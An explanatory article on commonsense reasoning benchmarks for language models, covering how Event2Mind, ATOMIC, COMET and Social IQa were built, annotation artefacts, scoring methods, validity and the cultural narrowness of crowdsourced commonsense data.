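# Specialised and general tests of commonsense reasoning in language models

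## What a commonsense benchmark is and how its score is made

A commonsense benchmark is a fixed set of questions that tests whether a language model, a program that learns to predict text, knows what people take for granted about everyday life. Some benchmarks cover only one kind of everyday knowledge, such as how people treat each other or how household objects behave. Others sample many kinds, and researchers treat the score as evidence about common sense as a whole. This broader interpretation needs justification because a single percentage can reflect several different abilities, and some ways of earning it involve no common sense.

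Commonsense knowledge is everyday knowledge about people, objects and events that most members of a community share and rarely state. Some of it is social. In *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) ask language models whether Alex, who has just spilled a home-cooked meal all over the floor, will want to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. Some of it is physical. In *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020) ask whether someone without a brush should apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick. Most adults can answer both questions, though few remember learning the answers. In *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, Storks, Gao and Chai (2019) distinguish commonsense knowledge from common knowledge, meaning well-known facts that people do state, such as that canine distemper is a disease of domestic animals. They consider the social and physical domains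 especially important because infants show a grasp of both before they can speak. The two often overlap. When someone drops a glass of water, we use physical knowledge to predict that the floor will be slippery and social knowledge to predict that the person will be embarrassed.

### Why text teaches the obvious badly

People seldom write down what their readers already know. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) attributes this to the maxim of quantity, the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. As a result, text tends to leave out what everyone knows and mention what is unusual, a pattern called reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme measured it in 2013. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats one of their examples, that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though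 motorcycle crashes may well be more common. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that "people murder" appears in text more often than "people breathe".

A model that only copied these frequencies would misrepresent the world, as some early models did. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, note that "green banana" outnumbers "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. When they asked RoBERTa, a model from 2019, for the colour of most bananas, it ranked green first. Larger models did much better. On objects with one typical colour, counting word pairs in books gave the right colour 43.9% of the time and RoBERTa 42.9%, while the largest GPT-3 model reached 82.3% after seeing five worked examples. So scale had overcome a good part of this bias by 2022, at least for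 colour, which is one of the simplest physical properties.

Scale has not helped everywhere. Kamath and colleagues studied models that learn from images with captions, and estimated that only about 0.1% of the captions in one collection of about two billion actually describe where objects are relative to each other. Using larger models and more captions of the same sort did not produce spatial reasoning. Captions are a special kind of text, so the result does not apply directly to text-only models, but it suggests that scale helps less when people rarely state the facts a model lacks.

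Reporting bias also makes some wrong answers harder to reject than others. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that impossible events barely appear in text, so models rightly give them low probability. Unlikely events are harder to reject because people write about them so much. A benchmark is therefore easier when its wrong answers are impossible rather than merely unlikely.

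### Having the knowledge and drawing the inference

A model that picks "mop up" may know that people clean up spilled food and have applied that knowledge to Alex, or it may have guessed or relied on a giveaway in the wording. If it answers wrongly, it may lack the knowledge or have failed to make the inference.

In *CIKQA*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2022) tried to separate knowledge from reasoning by supplying the knowledge. They gave each question some statements from a knowledge graph, a store of short statements linked by named relations, such as an event and its likely cause. Human annotators then marked whether the statements were enough to answer the question. When they were enough, a model that read them beat a plain model by 15.34 percentage points. When the statements came unfiltered from an automatic search and varied in quality, the gain was 4.17 points. Missing knowledge thus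 accounted for a fair share of the errors, though the underlying model was BERT-base, which was small even then.

Researchers can also test for knowledge with almost no inference. *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (Bhargava and Ng, 2022) describes the usual method, probing, in which researchers turn a stored fact into a sentence with a gap and see how the model fills it. Given a sentence about how many legs birds have, BERT filled the gap with "four".

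The reverse failure, in which a model has the knowledge but does not use it, persists in much stronger systems. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked models whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. The researchers then built 1,145 requests that each hide an impossibility behind numbers and practical detail. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time. The researchers selected requests that a strong model had already failed, so this figure does not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

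In a more informative follow-up, they took every response in which one of four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new responses were correct. But this test covers only cases in which the model had shown some awareness of the problem. For DeepSeek-R1, those were 16.1% of all requests. It never raised the problem in another 59.7%, and in those cases it may simply have lacked the knowledge.

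### Writing an answer or choosing one

In the free-generation format, the model receives an event and writes its own inferences. *Event2Mind* (Rashkin, Sap and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone drinking coffee in the morning, from which a reader might infer that the person wants to stay awake and feels alert. One of its measures is recall at 10, the share of cases in which an answer written by a human annotator appears among the ten that the model rates most probable. This measure is harsh because a sensible answer gets no credit if no annotator wrote it, so the researchers also asked people which of the model's ten answers made sense. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) uses the same format with a much larger knowledge graph and nine inference dimensions, such as what a person needed before an event.

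Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but how well they test commonsense depends on the distractors, the options that count as wrong. A Social IQa question has a context (the spilled meal), a question about it, and three options. One option is the gold answer, which counts as correct, and the other two are distractors. A PIQA question has a goal and two possible solutions. *Exploring and Analyzing Machine Commonsense Benchmarks* (Santos, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) compares the parts of seven benchmarks and finds that questions in one of them, CycIC, are also labelled with the kind of reasoning they need.

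### How crowdworkers write questions, and what leaks out

Most of these questions come from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. For PIQA, a worker glanced at a page of do-it-yourself instructions, then wrote a goal, a solution, and a "trick", a wrong solution that sounds right. Other workers answered the questions, and Bisk and colleagues dropped examples on which these workers disagreed. The instruction pages were included because reporting bias affects question writers too. Without them, workers kept writing about forks, knives, hammers and drills.

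An annotation artefact is an accidental pattern in how people wrote the answers that gives away the gold answer. It can arise because people write differently when they invent a wrong answer than when they state a true one. Wrong options may contain more negations, for example, or have a different emotional tone. The problem can be worse when a few people write much of a dataset, because their habits then affect all of it. In *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), ten of 122 workers wrote more than 85% of the questions. The same paper notes that models scored well on the Story Cloze Test, which asks for the right ending to a short story, from the endings alone.

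Hiding the question is now a standard check. When Sap and colleagues gave BERT-large only the three answers to each Social IQa question, it chose correctly 45.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 66.0% with the full question. They had already tried to give right and wrong options the same style by using correct answers to a different question about the same context as some of the distractors. The 12-point gain over guessing may not all come from artefacts, however. A model that rules out "run around in a mess" because hardly anyone ever wants to do that is using a kind of common sense.

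Bisk and colleagues filtered PIQA automatically. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 examples, used it to convert the rest into lists of numbers, and discarded those whose correct answer simple classifiers could predict from the numbers. This filtering affects the scores. BERT scored lowest of the three models they tested, which did not surprise them because they had built the dataset to be hard for BERT.

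### From a model's output to a percentage

The main score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the gold answer. Evaluators can get a choice from a model in several ways, which do not always give the same result.

Fine-tuning, the usual method when these benchmarks appeared, means further training a model on a benchmark's own training questions before the test. Sap and colleagues had 33,410 of them. They joined the context, the question and one option into a single string, which the model turned into a vector *h*. A small added network then computed a score, *l* = *W*₂ tanh(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), where *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b*₁ are numbers adjusted during training. A softmax converted the three options' scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the most probable option was the model's answer. The drawback of fine-tuning is that the model can learn the task's format,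 subject matter and artefacts all at once from the training questions.

Without fine-tuning, researchers rely on the probabilities the model already assigns to text. Log-likelihood scoring takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. For one-word answers, Liu and colleagues write the score of an answer *c* as *S*(*c*) = log *P*(*c* | prompt). For a longer answer, the score is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Each extra word adds a negative number to the sum, which favours short options, so evaluators usually divide the sum by the answer's length.

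Take Alex again, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms, and treat each word as one unit:

| Option | Probability of each word in turn | Sum of logs | Sum divided by number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| mop up | 0.02, 0.5 | −4.61 | −2.30 |
| taste the food | 0.005, 0.6, 0.5 | −6.50 | −2.17 |
| run around in the mess | 0.01, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | −6.95 | −1.39 |

The highest score is the one closest to zero. Using the plain sum, the model chooses "mop up" and is marked correct. After the length adjustment, the same probabilities make it choose "run around in the mess", because the later words of that phrase are easy to predict from the earlier ones.

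A model's score also depends on the prompt. Talmor and colleagues rewrote some questions as statements before scoring them, so that "What is usually next to a door?" with the option "wall" became "Wall is usually next to a door". In the colour study, a different prompt raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 55.5% to 62.2%. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the score of PaLM, a Google model, from 42.6% to 64.9% with no further training.

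The remaining method is to show the model all the options together and have it write its choice. This works even when a developer does not reveal the model's probabilities, and it lets the model compare the options, which it cannot do when it sees each one separately. However, the score then also depends on how well the model handles multiple-choice questions. When Kamath and colleagues tested counting in pictures, every text-generating model did better when it wrote a number within a given range than when it chose from a list. Two scores on the same benchmark are therefore hard to compare unless the method was the same.

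### Six benchmarks and two kinds of validity

A specialised benchmark tests only one kind of commonsense knowledge, while a general one samples many kinds and is meant to support a claim about common sense as a whole.

| Benchmark | Year | Kind of knowledge | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event2Mind | 2018 | Social: intents and reactions | Free generation | 24,716 events, 57,094 annotations |
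| ATOMIC | 2018 | Causes and effects of everyday events, mostly social | Knowledge graph, free generation | 877,108 inferences about 24,313 events |
| Social IQa | 2019 | Social | Multiple choice, 3 options | 37,588 questions |
| PIQA | 2020 | Physical | Multiple choice, 2 options | About 21,000 questions |
| CommonsenseQA | 2018 | General | Multiple choice, 5 options | 12,247 questions |
| CycIC | By 2020 | General | Multiple choice and true/false | 7,517 multiple-choice questions for training and development, plus true/false |

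The project page for *CommonsenseQA* gives a slightly smaller figure for the released version, 12,102. The CycIC count comes from Kejriwal and Shen's *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?* (2020) and excludes the test questions. CycIC also differs from the others in how its questions were made. Davis (2020) explains in *Question templates in the CycIC training set* that they were generated automatically from Cyc, a large store of hand-coded knowledge.

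Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. BERT scored 45.5% on Social IQa when given the answers without the questions, which weakens the benchmark's construct validity because it suggests that part of the score can come from something other than reasoning about the situation. Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts performance on other tasks that need the same ability. Kejriwal and Shen came close to testing this when they fine-tuned a model on one benchmark and evaluated it on others. Criterion validity doesn't guarantee construct validity, since a high score on one benchmark will predict high scores on others that share its artefacts, even if none of them measures common sense. A general test is harder to validate than a specialised one in both respects, because its questions have to cover the range its name implies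 and its score has to predict performance on kinds of everyday knowledge it didn't sample.

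## Event inferences in Event2Mind and ATOMIC

Event2Mind and ATOMIC record what people infer from short descriptions of other people's actions. Event2Mind covers why someone did something and how those involved feel afterwards. ATOMIC extends this to nine kinds of inference, including what the person had to do beforehand and what others will do next. Both are specialised, and Event2Mind describes its aim as limited. Both collect plausible inferences rather than questions with one right answer, so a score on either means something different from a score on Social IQa or PIQA.

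### How crowdworkers supplied intents and reactions

Rashkin and colleagues took more than half of their events from a collection of short everyday stories. The rest came from blogs, Google's counts of word sequences in books, and verb idioms in Wiktionary. A program picked out short verb phrases, kept the common ones, and then replaced each person with a placeholder such as PersonX or PersonY. Other details stayed in if the whole phrase was frequent enough, as in "PersonX eats pasta for dinner". Otherwise, a blank replaced "pasta".

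Placeholders make some events ambiguous. Eating PersonY's lunch has very different implications from eating one's own, so workers first marked which combinations of people made sense. This step removed 8,406 of 17,806 candidate events. The final 24,716 events use 1,333 different verbs.

Three crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk then annotated each event. They said whether PersonX had caused it willingly and, if so, gave up to three reasons. They wrote up to three feelings that PersonX might have afterwards. They also said whether the event affected anyone else and, if so, wrote up to three feelings for those people. For "PersonX starts to yell at PersonY", the reasons included expressing anger and getting PersonY's full attention. PersonX might feel frustrated, and PersonY might feel humiliated.

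Rashkin and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.45, measured as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often two workers agreed and *p*ₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0.45 means they disagreed 55% as often as chance would predict, which is only moderate agreement. It covers only the multiple-choice parts of the task, such as whether an event affects other people at all, and not whether workers wrote the same reasons or feelings. Rashkin and colleagues did not expect the same written answers, since someone who has just taken a test might feel relieved, stressed or both.

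### Recall at 10 and the answer "none"

The task that goes with Event2Mind is to generate intents and reactions for events that the model has not seen. Rashkin and colleagues used encoder-decoder models. The encoder compresses the words of an event into one vector, *h*, and three decoders turn that vector into PersonX's intent, PersonX's reaction and other people's reactions. In the simpler version, each decoder chooses from a fixed list of 14,034 words and short phrases. For intents, it computes

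*v* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training and *v* gives a probability for every phrase on the list. The other version writes its answer one word at a time. The models trained on 80% of the events, and the researchers kept 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test.

The best test results for recall at 10, the share of human answers found among the model's top ten, were 43% for intents, 44% for PersonX's reactions and 69% for other people's reactions. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that the models inferred other people's reactions much better than PersonX's intents and reactions, which would be odd.

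Rashkin and colleagues attribute the high figure of 69% to the large share of events that involve nobody else, since only 26% involve other people. When a worker left the field for others' reactions empty, the researchers treated the answer as "none", so a model that always included "none" among its ten guesses would score a hit on every blank without knowing anything about how people feel. The 69% is therefore weak evidence of social knowledge. The researchers also found that others' reactions were harder to predict when the event explicitly mentioned another person, which is when the inference matters most.

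### ATOMIC's nine inference dimensions

Sap and colleagues built ATOMIC from the same kinds of source and used the same placeholders, but asked workers many more questions about each event. The answers fall into nine inference dimensions. Labels beginning with "x" concern PersonX, and those beginning with "o" concern others. The example below, of someone giving gifts, comes from *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020), which describes a later version of the graph.

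| Dimension | What it records | "X gives Y gifts" | Content | Place in the causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why X did it | To be thoughtful | Mental state | Cause |
| xNeed | What X had to do first | Buy the presents | Event | Cause |
| xAttr | How others see X | Generous | Persona | Stative |
| xReact | How X feels | Good about themselves | Mental state | Effect |
| xWant | What X wants to do next | Hug Y | Event | Effect |
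| xEffect | What happens to X | Gets hugged | Event | Effect |
| oReact | How others feel | Appreciated | Mental state | Effect |
| oWant | What others want to do next | Open the gift | Event | Effect |
| oEffect | What happens to others | Y blushes | Event | Effect |

The last two columns group the same nine dimensions in two ways. Grouping by content separates mental states, events and persona, which is the character that others would attribute to X. Grouping by cause separates what led to the gift from what followed. "Stative" means that being generous is neither a cause nor an effect of this particular gift. The "o" dimensions include no causes because the person acting is usually the one who brings an event about.

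Some of the distinctions are subtle. Wanting to be thoughtful is X's reason for giving the gift, while buying it is a practical precondition. X may choose to hug Y, but being hugged is involuntary. Sap and colleagues also used this division between voluntary and involuntary inferences in designing their models.

For each dimension, up to three workers wrote up to four answers. They answered in their own words instead of choosing from categories, because a long list of categories would take time to learn and would restrict what they could express. They produced an average of 36 inferences per event. About 59% of inferences concern other events, 24% mental states and 16% persona.

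These inferences don't have to be compatible with each other. For the event "PersonX puts PersonX's trust in PersonY", *COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) gives "gets relieved" and "is betrayed" among the possible effects on PersonX. Each is reasonable to expect, but they are unlikely to occur together. Sap and colleagues describe the answers as a distribution over likely inferences. An entry in ATOMIC records something that could well follow from an event but isn't certain to.

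### Why 48% and 86% are hard to compare

Sap and colleagues tested their models on events absent from the training data. They put events with the same first two content words in the same split, so that near-copies could not appear in both the training and test data. They compared the models' output with the workers' answers using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. They called BLEU crude because a sensible inference in different words gets no credit, so they also used human judges for a better measure.

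Human judges scored the models by precision at 10, the share of a model's ten most probable answers that people accept as valid. Five workers marked which of the ten answers they found valid for each dimension of 100 test events. If a human annotator wrote "tired" and a model wrote "exhausted", the model would get no credit for recall but could still get credit for precision. The best model reached 47.9%, while judges who rated ATOMIC's own inferences in the same way accepted 86.2%.

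The best model processed voluntary and involuntary dimensions separately and beat nine independent models by 2.6 points. Its scores ranged from 71.2% on PersonX's feelings to 26.5% on what happens to others. Human entries scored 95.2% and 84.6% on the same two dimensions.

Part of this gap comes from the test. The models had to give ten answers every time, while workers could stop when they ran out of good ideas. Bosselut and colleagues showed how much this matters by asking the same trained model, COMET, for different numbers of answers:

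| Source of the inferences | Answers per dimension | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of Sap and colleagues | 10 | 47.9% |
| COMET | 10 | 56.5% |
| COMET | 5 | 57.6% |
| COMET | 2 | 63.3% |
| COMET | 1 | 77.5% |
| Crowdworkers (ATOMIC entries) | Varied | 86.2% |

COMET scores 21 points higher when it gives only its most probable answer, although the knowledge stored in the model is the same. This closes most of the apparent gap with human performance.

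Using "none" as an answer raised recall in Event2Mind but lowered precision in ATOMIC. If an event affects nobody else, the right answer for others is "none". A model can give that answer only once in a list of ten, so even a good model gets nine wrong and scores 10%. Bosselut and colleagues cite this as one reason for the low scores on the three "o" dimensions. When COMET gave only one answer, its score for what others want next rose from 44.5% to 80.0%, close to the 83.1% for human entries.

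COMET seems to have been poor at predicting what will happen to someone. For effects on PersonX, it scored 55.5% with ten answers and 53.0% with one, against 83.9% for human entries, so this weakness, unlike some others, doesn't seem to be a result of the scoring method.

### Stores of inferences rather than exams

NYU's *Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, a catalogue of tests and resources, lists Event2Mind and the 2020 version of ATOMIC under "Symbolic and Knowledge Graphs", alongside knowledge bases such as ConceptNet and Cyc. That seems right, because ATOMIC gives each event a list of acceptable inferences that isn't assumed to be complete, whereas a Social IQa question has one correct answer out of three. The generation task tested what a model could learn from the collection.

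The events have almost no context, so an answer that matches a worker's can still be wrong in a particular situation. *Evidence-Aware Inferential Text Generation with Vector Quantised Variational AutoEncoder* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "PersonX reads PersonY's diary". The workers inferred that PersonX wants to know PersonY's secrets and will feel guilty. Neither inference would make much sense if PersonY had invited PersonX to read the diary.

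Guo and colleagues tried to supply the missing background by searching 11,038 story books for passages that resembled each event. Their model then chose a passage and used it to write the inference. It scored 15.4 BLEU on ATOMIC, compared with COMET's 15.1. The gain is hard to interpret because it is small, BLEU ignores paraphrases, and the people who wrote the reference answers hadn't seen the background either.

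A score on these datasets thus depends not only on the model's knowledge but also on the number of answers it must give, the wording annotators chose and how lenient the judges are. Unlike Social IQa, these datasets have no guessing rate to compare the score with. They also have no natural pass mark. The scores are still useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but comparing 56.5% on ATOMIC with 66.0% on Social IQa doesn't show which kind of social inference is harder for a model.

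Rashkin and colleagues also used a trained Event2Mind model to infer what characters in 772 film scripts intended and felt. It linked women's actions more with family and friendship, and men's more with achievement and violence. The placeholders hid each character's gender from the model, so the difference had to come from the actions the scripts gave the characters. This use requires the inferences to be reasonable on average, a much weaker requirement than getting each one right.

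### COMET and the physical relations of ATOMIC 2020

A collection of 24,313 events covers only a tiny part of what people do, and a sentence in a story or conversation rarely matches one of them word for word. *Paragraph-level Commonsense Transformers with Recurrent Memory* (2020) gives this as the reason for COMET, which generates inferences for new events instead of looking them up.

To build COMET, Bosselut and colleagues took GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, and fine-tuned it on ATOMIC. Each training example joined an event, a dimension and an inference into one sequence, such as "PersonX goes to the mall", *xIntent*, "to buy clothes". The model learned to predict the inference from the other two parts by minimising

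*L* = −Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | all earlier words)

where the sum runs over the words of the inference. After training, a user could enter an ordinary sentence such as "Eric wants to see a movie", with no placeholders, and get inferences along all nine dimensions.

Bosselut and colleagues also trained a version of COMET with the same design but no pretraining on ordinary text. Its precision at 10 was 49.5%, barely above the 47.9% of the earlier models, while the full COMET scored 56.5%. Most of COMET's improvement therefore came from what GPT had learned before it was trained on ATOMIC, so reporting bias had not kept all of this knowledge out of the text.

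Hwang and colleagues then expanded the graph into ATOMIC 2020, which has about 1.33 million entries and 23 relations. Nine relations are the original social dimensions, seven concern physical objects and other entities, and seven concern how events follow from or prevent each other. The largest of the new relations is ObjectUse, for which workers named both normal and inventive uses of things, such as using a popcorn bucket to hold popcorn or as a hat. The second largest is HinderedBy, which records what might stop someone from reaching a goal, such as an allergy that prevents them from adopting a cat.

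Adding physical relations made ATOMIC broader, but the result, which Hwang and colleagues call general-purpose, is not a balanced sample of everyday knowledge. By their counts, 69% of the entries are still social, about 16% are physical and 15% concern events. The 165,590 entries on object uses make up four-fifths of the physical part, while only 3,345 entries cover what things are made of.

The original ATOMIC and ConceptNet, an older graph of statements about words and objects, each contained less than 1% of the other, which suggests that any one collection misses a lot. ATOMIC 2020, which imported part of ConceptNet, contained just under half of the commonsense portion of ConceptNet used in the comparison. The matching depended on wording, so the overlap in meaning may be higher. Even so, Hwang and colleagues concluded that no hand-built graph would ever cover enough, and proposed judging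 graphs by how well models learn from them.

Workers also rated 3,000 entries from each graph. They accepted 91.3% of the entries in ATOMIC 2020 and 88.5% of those in the original ATOMIC, a difference that was not statistically significant. The acceptance rate for ObjectUse was only 82.3%, probably because some raters found the inventive uses far-fetched.

Raters could accept an entry as "always/often" true or "sometimes/likely" true. Most accepted social entries got the weaker rating, while accepted physical entries got the stronger one slightly more often. This suggests that social knowledge, more than physical knowledge, is about what is likely. If so, a social test with one gold answer depends more on context and shared assumptions than a physical test does, though the ratings don't measure how much this affects any particular benchmark.

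The 2020 comparison with language models quickly became outdated. Workers accepted 84.5% of the inferences from a COMET model trained on the new graph and 73.0% of those from GPT-3, which had over 400 times as many parameters but was given only a few examples. They accepted 36.6% of the inferences from GPT-2, which was given no examples. On HinderedBy, GPT-2's answers were plausible 1.3% of the time, compared with 85% for COMET's.

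That last jump is too large to explain by new knowledge alone. The test events did not appear in the training data, so the trained model must have relied partly on what it had already learned from text. Hwang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a graph may help a model express what it already encodes. A low score from a model without this fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret, since the model may have misinterpreted what kind of answer was wanted.

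### How researchers use ATOMIC in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly uses ATOMIC as a source of inferences or as a vocabulary for organising them. Systems that respond to people in distress are a common example. *Mind2* (2025) lists several that use ATOMIC or COMET to work out what a user feels and why. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qi, 2026) applies COMET to a conversation and a short description of the situation to infer the speaker's intentions, needs, wants and feelings, and the effects on the speaker.

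Qi warns that irrelevant inferences can make the response worse. ATOMIC lists things that could plausibly be true of almost anyone in a situation, so many of them won't be true of the particular person in the conversation. The system therefore weights each type of inference by how closely it relates to the conversation, and uses the weighted inferences again as it writes each word. It recognised emotions better than the earlier system it builds on.

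Other researchers use ATOMIC's relations without its entries. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 expand lines of dialogue along dimensions taken from ATOMIC. *Robust Misinformation Detection by Visiting Potential Commonsense Conflict* (2025) uses relations from the 2020 version to extract everyday claims from news articles. In both cases, a language model does work that earlier researchers would have needed the graph to do.

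Researchers have also used the entries as raw data. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) describes a search for a small set of basic event types, such as a change of location or possession, and tests it on 2,000 ATOMIC events. A program sorted the resulting changes by matching patterns in their wording and put 76.9% of them in a "generic" class. The workers' answers are hard to sort because they were written in free text, which let workers record almost anything.

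### Whose common sense ATOMIC contains

If commonsense knowledge is what a community shares, ATOMIC records that of a narrow community. Sap and colleagues did not report where their workers lived, but *GD-COMET* (Bhatia and Shwartz, 2023) describes them as North American. The 86.2% validity rate doesn't remove this concern, because the judges came from the same crowdsourcing platform as the writers and would accept any assumption the two groups shared.

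Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson made this criticism soon after ATOMIC's release, in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020). They point out that an American invited to a wedding would probably set aside half a day and expect about 100 guests, while many people in India would set aside several days and expect hundreds. They adapted ATOMIC's questions to ask people in both countries about six occasions, including weddings, funerals and birthdays. With only 77 responses, they drew no statistical conclusions, but they showed that ATOMIC's method could record such differences.

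Bhatia and Shwartz looked at what happens to a model trained on the narrower data. Given "PersonX eats a dutch baby", COMET took the name of the pancake literally. They first trained its underlying language model on 770,000 statements about different cultures, and then on ATOMIC 2020 as before. They called the result GD-COMET and tested both versions as helpers for a system that answers questions about scenes from films and television:

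| Region of the scenes | No added inferences | With COMET | With GD-COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 65.3% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| South Asia | 64.9% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
| Africa | 58.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| East Asia | 47.9% | 49.6% | 53.1% |

COMET helped slightly with Western and East Asian scenes and not with the others, though these differences are small and the test has only 328 images. GD-COMET helped with scenes from every region. Its advantage over COMET was largest for Africa, at 7 points, which fits the idea that COMET lacked cultural knowledge. But it also gained 3 points on Western scenes, about as much as on East Asian ones, so some of the benefit may have come from having more knowledge of any kind.

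Researchers can now get inferences from a language model instead of from crowdworkers. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) call ATOMIC and its successors largely Western-centric and use GPT-4o to generate similar graphs for five countries. Two native speakers from each country rated samples and judged 96.6% of the English entries for England correct, compared with 81.0% to 89.2% of those for China, Egypt, Japan and Indonesia. When GPT-4o wrote in the local language, correctness fell for all four of those countries, to 70.7% for Indonesia. A language model can produce inferences about more places than a group of American workers can, but it is also culturally biased.

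Sorting knowledge by country may not be enough either. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people in five regions of India about everyday customs. They accepted an answer for a region when at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, but those answers matched on only 52 (39.4%). The standard for a match was strict, since "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers to a question about festive clothes.

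All four studies tested new material rather than ATOMIC's own entries, so they don't show how many of its 877,108 inferences people elsewhere would reject. The share probably varies a lot by event. Someone baking bread needs ingredients first in any country, but what a wedding guest needs to do beforehand depends on whose wedding it is. The same uncertainty applies to Social IQa, whose questions were developed from ATOMIC events.

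## Social reasoning in Social IQa

Social IQa turns ATOMIC's open-ended lists of inferences into multiple-choice questions. Sap and colleagues wanted to measure the social understanding an AI assistant would need around people, such as knowing to call for help when an elderly person falls. This required wrong answers that were easy for people to reject but hard for models.

### From an event to a question

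The question about Alex started as the ATOMIC event "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor". A crowdworker added a name and filled the blank to make the sentence "Alex spilled food all over the floor." A program then turned ATOMIC's inference dimensions into questions, skipping any that ATOMIC's workers had marked "none" for that event. The dimension for what PersonX wants next became "What will Alex want to do next?"

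In the next task, a worker saw the sentence with one of these questions and expanded the sentence into a context, adding that the spill made a huge mess. The worker could also reword the question to make it more specific. The instructions asked for 7 to 25 extra words, but the finished contexts average about 14 words in total, so workers seem to have stayed near the lower limit.

The same worker then wrote two right answers and two wrong ones. The wrong answers had to resemble the right ones in topic, length and style but be subtly incorrect. Handwritten wrong answers like these can easily contain annotation artefacts.

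### Right answers to a different question

Sap and colleagues collected two more distractors for each question by a method they call question switching. They showed workers the same context with a question from a different but similar dimension, and asked for two correct answers. For the spilled meal, the other question was what Alex needed to do beforehand, and the answers were "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". Both fit the story, but neither is something Alex would want to do next.

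Some wrong options in Social IQa are correct answers to a different question about the same context. This hides style cues because the workers who wrote them were trying to write something true, and there is no reason for them to contain more negations or sound more hostile than right answers. They also fit the context, so a model that picks the option most closely related to the story, without considering the question, can easily pick the wrong one.

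To check the style, Sap and colleagues used a dictionary that rates words for valence (how pleasant they are), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much control they suggest). They compared the average ratings of different kinds of answer using Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages and *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings. Researchers usually call a *d* below 0.2 small. The *d* between right answers and question-switched answers was at most 0.1. Handwritten wrong answers differed from right answers considerably more than question-switched ones did in valence and dominance, though all three kinds had similar arousal. Length was also little help in identifying the right answer, since right answers averaged 3.65 words and wrong ones 3.58.

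Averages like these can miss other cues, and question switching may introduce one. In one question, Kai has used Will's computer to order something online, and the model must say what Kai will want to do next. One option, "wanted to save money on shipping", looks like an answer to why Kai did it, and a reader can reject it from the past tense alone.

To assemble each question, Sap and colleagues picked one of the right answers at random and kept the two distractors least implied by it. If "mop up" is right, for example, "clean the floor" would be a bad distractor because anyone who mops up is also cleaning the floor. This selection can remove all the question-switched answers. For example, the final question about Alex offers neither "have slippery hands" nor "get ready to eat".

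Evidence from another benchmark suggests that switched answers are hard because they are true of the situation. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) examines Social-IQ, a set of questions about videos that is separate from Social IQa. In 1,264 of its questions, the wrong options had been replaced with right answers to other questions. This made the questions harder for two models that could see and hear the videos, but had little effect on models that only read text, probably because the new options match what happens in the video and so can mislead only a model with access to it.

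### Votes, filters and question types

Three workers answered each question, and Sap and colleagues took the majority's choice as the correct answer, dropping questions without a majority. Agreement was fairly high, with a kappa of 0.70. Five more workers checked the development and test questions. A classifier trained to spot stylistic differences then removed some of the easier questions from these two sets.

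Of the final 37,588 questions, 33,410 are for training, 1,954 for development and 2,224 for testing. Some surveys quote a larger figure from an earlier version. Questions that came from the same ATOMIC event are in the same set, so no test event appears in the training set.

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, counted the development questions by dimension. The shares match those that the original paper gives for the whole dataset:

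| Question type | Example | Questions | Share | About someone other than the main actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | What will Kai want to do next? | 568 | 29% | 230 |
| Reactions | How would Robin feel afterwards? | 415 | 21% | 192 |
| Descriptions | How would you describe Alex? | 287 | 15% | 0 |
| Motivations | Why did Sydney do this? | 238 | 12% | 0 |
| Needs | What does Remy need to do before this? | 228 | 12% | 0 |
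| Effects | What will happen to Sasha? | 218 | 11% | 119 |

Half of the questions are therefore about what someone will want or feel afterwards. Only 28% are about anyone other than the main actor, because ATOMIC has no causes or descriptions for other people.

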